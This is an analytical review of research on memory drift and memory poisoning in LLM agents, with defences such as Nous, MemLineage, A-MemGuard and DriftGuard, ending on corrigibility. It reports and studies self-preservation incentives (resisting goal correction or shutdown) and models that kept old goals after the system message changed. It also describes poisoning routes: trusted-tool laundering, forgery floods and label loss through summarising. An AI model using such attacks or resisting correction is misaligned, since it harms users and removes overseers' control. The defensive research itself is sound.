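Even an accurate memory can change how an agent handles an unrelated task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When she asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

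Their benchmark has 105 such scenarios, covering five traits (such as impatience and thrift) and seven professional fields. For each one, they compared the agent's settings when its memory contained five or six anecdotes showing the trait with its settings when it contained neutral anecdotes. The score is

Δ = r₁ − r₀,

where r₁ is the share of important settings that got worse with the trait memories and r₀ is the share that got worse with the neutral ones. Across eight models, r₁ ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and r₀ from 0.05 to 0.12.

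These results are worst cases, because a second model rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximise the effect, and the memories often used the same words as the tool's settings. When the experimenters swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4, so shared vocabulary explains only part of it. The experimenters also tested real, public tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 as susceptible, and the experimenters induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, a memory about taking risks led the model to make a private software project public.

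In Llama 3.3 70B, the trait memories moved the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty. When Dabas and colleagues pushed the activations back, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases where it had drifted. So a sentence describing the user acts partly as an instruction to the agent. The difference in direction of fit between beliefs and goals, which philosophers treat as basic, does not reliably hold in the model's processing.

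These results are relevant to goals, although every planted memory is a belief about the user. An agent that applies the user's impatience to professional work is in effect following a standing rule that nobody gave it. Belief revision can't remove the rule, because the memory is true and doesn't contradict anything.

Memory systems can make this worse. When the experimenters delivered the memories through Mem0 and two other systems, the systems often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive. A note that Dana buys the cheapest flights for her own holidays might become "prefers the cheapest option", which the purchasing assistant could then apply to safety equipment.

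Neither defence tested was enough. Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate model that filtered memories by relevance removed all the harmful ones from the benchmark, where personal and professional matters are easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory, for example, was that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet.

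### Whether drift keeps growing

Conversation and reading can change what a model says it believes. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political beliefs after reading texts from the opposing side. The models' tool choices changed in line with their stated beliefs. Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but a model's view of a moral dilemma is close to a value, and an agent that acts on its new view may have drifted.

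Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off, rather than growing with every exchange until a long-lived agent abandons its commitments. They measured drift in three small or medium-sized open models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to its next words with those GPT-4.1 assigned, given the same conversation. In one task, a model had to write exactly three formal bullet points while a user kept asking for a more conversational style. In another, it played a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight.

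The difference, D, fluctuated without a steady rise. To estimate where it would settle, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as a straight line:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6. Reminders also raised the scores that another model gave the replies, although in some cases drift resumed afterwards.

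The evidence that drift levels off is weaker than it looks. Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models and would choose different words from the first turn, so there would be a steady gap even if the model never drifted. A negative b is also weak evidence, because random variation around a fixed gap would produce one even if nothing moved the model back towards its goal. Dongre and colleagues also give a formula for the maximum distance between D and its settled level, but with strong enough reminders that maximum eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

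The conversations also lasted only about ten turns. Arike and colleagues saw drift grow over phases of up to 64 steps, and the customer-service agent that got worse around its sixtieth conversation had seemed stable for much longer than ten turns. Both results are compatible with drift levelling off in a short conversation.

The evidence for reminders is stronger, because it comes from comparing the same models with and without them. Constraint pinning restores a rule that compaction has removed, whereas these reminders repeated a goal that was still in the conversation. Repeating p just before each purchase might therefore help the purchasing assistant even if the rule has never been lost from its memory.

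### Whether models revise by the postulates

*AGM-Bench* tests whether a model's beliefs change as belief revision theory requires, whereas the experiments so far measured behaviour. It tests seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios. These cover six postulates for a single revision, including Success, Consistency and Inclusion, as well as the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision.

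All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning they usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion, as well as Preservation, the requirement that beliefs unrelated to the new information stay the same. A purchasing assistant with these faults might learn that Acme is no longer pre-cleared and also drop the approval rule.

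Models performed worse under repeated revision, in two opposite ways. They kept using retracted information, and they gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on a single revision but got worse faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. In 2024, about 30 models had already generally struggled to revise appropriately on Belief-R, a test in which an added premise can undercut an earlier conclusion.

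Some of these failures do not violate the AGM postulates. Rott showed that an agent can satisfy every AGM postulate and still forget almost everything when an input contradicts its beliefs. Preservation is a stricter requirement, and it resembles Parikh's principle, which conflicts with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. If preservation and Parikh's principle are the same, no agent could meet every requirement in every case, but a model that drops an unrelated belief for no reason has still made a mistake.

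The high score on Success is also less reassuring for an agent than for a reasoner, because an agent may be given false information, such as in a stranger's email, whereas the new statement in a logic exercise is stipulated to be true.

AGM-Bench directly tests only beliefs. Its results apply to goals to the extent that an agent stores them as sentences, as the purchasing assistant does with p, because a model that drops unrelated sentences can also drop p. It doesn't test whether a model acts on the sentences it keeps, so the trading agents that identified the right goal but held the wrong stocks would not have failed it for that mismatch. To test whether an agent both keeps a goal and acts on it, researchers could give it a spending rule, feed it a long series of unrelated corrections, and then check what it says about the rule and what it buys.

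## Ranking memories by source while keeping correction possible

AGM-Bench found that language models readily accept new statements, so an agent's memory system has to decide how much weight each statement deserves. Recency, repetition and confident wording are poor guides because an attacker can always send another message and word it confidently. An attacker usually has less control over the channel a message comes through. The plumber can write anything in an email but can't send it through the firm's policy system. Provenance, the record of where a stored item came from and through which channel, is therefore a good candidate for the ordering that belief revision theory requires but doesn't supply.

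### Trust capped by the channel

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory system that keeps a list of possible values for each attribute of a person or thing, with probabilities that add up to 1. The purchasing assistant's list for "approval for urgent repairs" might have two values, "needed" and "not needed".

Each new claim has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If the claim is that the value is x, and there are n possible values, the likelihood L is

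L(x) = r, and L(v) = (1 − r)/(n − 1) for every other value v.

Nous multiplies each value's old probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule. The reliability is

r = min(source trust, wording confidence).

Hesitant wording can lower a claim's reliability score, but confident wording can't raise it above the limit for its channel. Singh shows why the limit is necessary. When a language model scored reliability from wording alone, false claims written in an authoritative style averaged 0.96, and hedged ones averaged 0.25.

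Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that urgent repairs need approval, and someone tells it that they don't. The firm trusts email from strangers at 0.2 and messages from Dana at 0.95.

| Who says "not needed" | Source trust | Wording | r | Probability of "needed" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber, if only wording counts | Ignored | 0.96 | 0.96 | 27% |
| Plumber | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 97% |
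| Dana, speaking firmly | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 32% |
| Dana, speaking tentatively | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 96% |

The limit stops the plumber's email from overturning the rule, but it also makes the assistant treat his denial as evidence for the rule. This happens because, when there are two values, a reliability below 0.5 means that the source is wrong more often than right. That makes sense for a habitual liar but not for a stranger who is merely uninformed. The last row is worse, because Dana is entitled to drop the rule, yet her polite wording makes the assistant more confident that it still holds.

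### What the tests of Nous found

Singh simulated an agent that had learned a fact from four trusted claims and then received up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2. An agent that kept the newest claim, believed the majority or relied on confident wording adopted the falsehood in every trial with 50 false claims, while an agent with the channel limit adopted it in none. When Singh gave the false claims the same trust as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time, so the protection comes from ranking the sources, not from Bayes's rule.

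The protection held at any volume for channels with a trust of up to 0.5, and failed above about 0.55. Under the formula, when there are two possible values, a claim of reliability 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, but one of reliability 0.55 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.22. Fifty such claims multiply the odds by about 23,000, which is not quite enough to outweigh four trusted claims of reliability 0.95, which together multiply the opposing odds by about 130,000. At 0.6, fifty claims multiply the odds by more than 600 million.

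By the same formula, the limit falls as the number of possible values, n, rises, because a claim supports the value it states whenever r is above 1/n. If the assistant is considering six approval thresholds, repeated claims from a channel with a trust of only 0.2 can gradually change its belief. Nous adds each new value it receives to the list, so an attacker could lower the limit by mentioning several thresholds and then keep repeating one.

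An attacker can also avoid the limit by passing a false claim through a tool the agent trusts. If the tool reads the attacker's data and passes it on, the agent gives the claim the tool's high trust. This attack succeeded 100% of the time, but success fell to 0% when the claim kept the low trust of its original source. Singh shows that tracking the original source is necessary but leaves building this tracking to future work.

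The limit also blocks true corrections, because those arriving through a low-trust channel look the same as an attack. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the cases with the most conflicting claims.

All these tests are synthetic, and Singh assigned each source its trust level in advance, so they don't show whether a real system could assign the right trust levels itself. Nous helps only when sources differ in reliability. On three conversations from the LoCoMo memory test, which contains few contradictions, keeping the newest value did as well as the Bayesian update.

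Another feature of Nous would be risky for standing rules. It makes beliefs less certain over time unless something confirms them, by mixing their probabilities with an even split. If the assistant keeps 99% of its old distribution each day, a rule held at 90% falls to about 65% after 100 days, just because nobody has mentioned it. A firm could slow the decay for rules, but the tests did not cover this feature.

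### Following a memory back to its origin

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) provides the kind of tracking that Nous needs. Each memory has a cryptographic signature that shows who wrote it. But if the assistant summarises the plumber's email, the signature on the summary shows only the assistant. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one, and how strongly each influenced it.

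Every entry has a level T, from 0 for trusted sources, such as the user, to 3 for external ones, such as a web page. A derived entry c takes the level of its least trusted strong parent:

T(c) = the highest T(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

Here w(p, c) is the influence of p on c, between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.3 and the assistant writes a note based on Dana's rules and the plumber's email. If the email's influence on the note is 0.5, the note gets level 3. Entrenchment orderings use the same arithmetic, ranking a conjunction only as high as its weaker part.

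Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of steps if the strength of every link is above the threshold. The proof is a simple induction, but influence is hard to measure. If a judging model scores the email's influence at 0.2 when the threshold is 0.3, or if the program fails to record the email as a parent, the note has no untrusted parent and counts as trusted. Repeated summarising can also remove the label. If the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, the fifth is about 0.22, which is below the same threshold. The safest method gives every entry in the prompt an influence of 1, but it also marks notes as untrusted when the email never affected them.

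The agent can still read a memory with a high level, but can't use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment. For each such action, the operator lists which kinds of source may supply each detail. For example, the operator might allow a payment's recipient to come from a trusted bill but not from a note on a web page. Under these rules, the assistant can remember the plumber's claim that Dana approved the repair on Friday, but can't make a payment based on it. Neither an entrenchment ordering nor a protected core would stop the claim, because it contradicts nothing.

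In a scripted test of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tasks with a live model that they had set up to trust instructions in tool output. The attack succeeded in all six tasks without a defence or with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage. When the program only refused suspicious payments, the agent completed two of the six original tasks. When it replaced the attacker's details with ones from a trusted bill, the agent completed four. Ouyang and Hou had labelled the trusted bills themselves, but a real firm's software would have to do this.

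Stricter settings close some of the gaps but bring back the problem with corrections. One setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent. This stops an attacker who gets the parent omitted but also blocks a legitimate instruction that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again.

### Defences that look at agreement or effects

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's memories with each other instead of ranking their sources. For each request, it retrieves several related memories and has the model reason from each one separately. It discards memories that lead to reasoning that departs from the consensus, and stores the faulty reasoning as a "lesson". The agent checks its plan against these lessons before acting.

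In an agent that handled health records, this cut the success rate of one attack at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The attack still affected the final result in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and search method. Attacks that planted false records through ordinary queries succeeded about 25% of the time, down from about 67%.

The method assumes that most stored records are good. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it by flooding the memory with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus. The check also has nothing to compare when the agent has only one relevant record, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips it in that case. A correction also starts out in the minority. If three old records give the threshold as $500 and one new record from Dana gives $800, hers is the outlier.

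Metadata can expose some floods. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave signs in the metadata that checking the content alone would miss.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure what each memory causes the agent to do. During development, they rewrite one memory to remove anything that looks harmful, rerun the rest of the task and compare the two runs. They record whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, prevented an attack, prevented a policy violation or made a failing task succeed. Doing this for every memory during real work would be too slow, so they train a small model to predict the results. When the predicted risk is high enough, another model rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

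DriftGuard did better than A-MemGuard in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark Pan and colleagues tested. For dormant memories on one benchmark, it reduced attack success from 77% to 3%, while A-MemGuard reduced it to 12%. It added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 for A-MemGuard. But finding the harmful memory is still hard. On MPBench, DriftGuard's ranking of memories by risk scored 0.24, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one 0.04.

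Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses harm that several memories cause together, as in the divided attacks described earlier. Commitments pose another difficulty, because a new rule from Dana is supposed to change what the assistant does, so a large effect doesn't indicate an attack. The firm has to rely on the rewriting model to recognise a legitimate rule from its text.

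| Method | Basis for trust | Main weakness | Risk to a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous | Channel, lowered by hesitant wording | False content passed on by a trusted tool | Outweighed if the channel is weak or the wording tentative |
| MemLineage | Least trusted strong parent | Missing or underestimated links | Can't justify a sensitive action without a trusted source |
| A-MemGuard | Agreement with other memories | Forgeries that outnumber true records | Discarded as an outlier |
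| DriftGuard | Predicted effect on behaviour | Harm from several memories together | Possibly rewritten as an attack |

### Firm goals and openness to correction

Each of these methods can lead the agent to reject a correction it should accept. Rejecting a correction to a fact makes the agent less accurate, while rejecting a correction to a goal raises an older disagreement about whether an agent should defend its goals at all.

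The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed agents would have a reason to preserve their goals, whatever those goals were, because an agent judges possible futures by its current goals. In his example, an arsonist changes a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent can foresee that its changed self would destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Its wish to preserve its goal is instrumental, because it wants to protect the books.

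An operator may want the agent's goals to resist change too. If a good enough argument can make a purchasing assistant give up its approval rule, anyone who argues well can get around the rule. A stable goal also makes the assistant predictable, so a company that tests it in March can expect the same behaviour in June.

The argument applies no matter who is making the change, which is a problem if the agent's designers gave it the wrong goal. The agent then has the same reason to resist them as to resist the arsonist. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite its default incentives to resist. On this definition, an agent that accepts a correction only after becoming convinced of it is not corrigible. Even if the agent is open-minded, a mistaken goal could distort its judgement of the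 arguments.

Soares and colleagues found it hard to design an agent that accepts correction. If an agent with a shutdown button expects a value of 10 when nobody presses the button and 2 when somebody does, it has a reason to block the button. A designer could add 8 to the value of being shut down, which would make the agent indifferent between the two outcomes. But then the agent would also have no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into any other agent it creates.

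The entry that records Dana's right to change the rules is a button of this kind in the assistant's memory. Compaction could drop that entry like any other. An assistant that merely didn't mind being corrected would have no reason to restore it, and might later refuse a change that Dana was entitled to make. The commitment to accept correction therefore also needs protection from drift.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility. They add that models' inability to pursue a goal steadily over a long task currently limits risks such as deception, so a steadier agent with a bad goal would be more dangerous. Their experiments give the worry about corrigibility some support, since Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept their old goal when the system message changed. Menon and colleagues could not say whether the models had overlooked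 the change or chosen to ignore it.

However, GPT-5.1 resisted pressure in the same experiments and still adopted the new goal. A model can evidently resist one source while accepting a new goal from another, at least in a simple simulation where the system message clearly comes from the operator.

### One channel for news and another for changes

This suggests that an agent could reconcile the two aims by protecting a commitment against ordinary inputs while letting a named authority change it through a separate channel. Booth's second operation similarly revises a core that ordinary inputs can't change.

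The design must distinguish reliability from authority, which Nous doesn't do. A bank's software may be extremely reliable about the firm's balance, but it has no authority over the approval rule. Dana can abolish that rule even if she often gets Acme's phone number wrong. Her decision ends the rule, rather than providing evidence that it has already ended. So if she has clearly made a decision, it shouldn't matter how many older records support the rule or how hesitantly she speaks. MemLineage comes closer to making this distinction, because it lets an operator specify which sources may authorise which details.

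On the Saturday of the burst pipe, the assistant would store the plumber's message as an unverified claim and ask Dana through the firm's approval software. Her answer should cover only that payment. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT (Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a confirmation applies to one exact value and one tool. If Dana confirms $900 for Acme, the assistant can't treat that as permission to pay $1,200 or as a new rule about repairs. To change the rule, she would edit the policy, and the assistant would then recheck notes that depended on the old version.

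Asking also reduces the problem that Singh measured. When a true correction arrives through a weak channel, the assistant no longer has to either believe it or ignore it, because it can pass the correction to someone who can check it. But this takes Dana's time, and if the assistant sends her forty questions a day, she may start approving them without reading them.

### How AI companies rank instructions

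AI companies' rankings of instructions apply mainly within the prompt. OpenAI ranks its own policies along with the instructions. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels in the December 2025 version of OpenAI's rules as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules, most of which are prohibitions, from defaults that users or developers can override. For example, a user's request to be roasted generally outranks the default policy against abuse, but no user can override the safety rules on making a bomb.

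*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises how an earlier version of the Spec settled conflicts between instructions at the same level of authority. Explicit instructions beat implicit ones, then later instructions beat earlier ones. By default, the model ignored instructions in untrusted data. This is close to the hand-made ranking of criteria that Doyle expected people to fall back on. Recency matters only between instructions of equal standing, so a new email from a stranger can't override an older rule set by the operator.

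The ranking works only if each instruction keeps its rank when it enters memory. HERMES copies stored memory into the system message, so a stranger's text could take on the operator's rank. Each entry has to keep its rank label through storage, summarising and retrieval, which MemLineage is designed to ensure.

### Forged and mistaken authority

A separate channel is only as secure as the check on who is using it. Even constraint pinning sometimes failed against a message disguised as an operator's update. Software outside the model can check a signature much more reliably than the model can judge a message by its text, though a signature shows only that someone used Dana's key. Ouyang and Hou assume attackers can't steal keys, but an attacker who took over Dana's account would have all her authority.

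Dana can also pass on an attack without knowing it. MemLineage treats the user's own prompts as trusted, so if she pastes the plumber's email into a request and writes "please deal with this", it may treat the plumber's words as trusted too. To prevent this, the program would have to separate her request from the text she is quoting, and people don't always mark quoted text.

Recording where an instruction came from doesn't help when the real authority is wrong. A fraudster might persuade Dana that Acme has a new bank account, or she might abolish the approval rule because she misread the financial accounts. In either case, her instruction would be authentic and within her powers. OpenAI's hierarchy has the same problem at the top, because whoever controls the platform level can change the other rules, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

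A firm can limit the damage by requiring a second signature for important changes, delaying them for a day or keeping the old rule ready to restore. It can also prevent Dana from changing some rules, but then somebody else has to be able to correct them if they turn out to be wrong. Letting the assistant overrule her is the riskiest option, because it depends on the assistant's judgement, which is what correction is meant to check. The assistant can still object, explain what looks wrong and ask her to confirm, as long as it accepts her answer.
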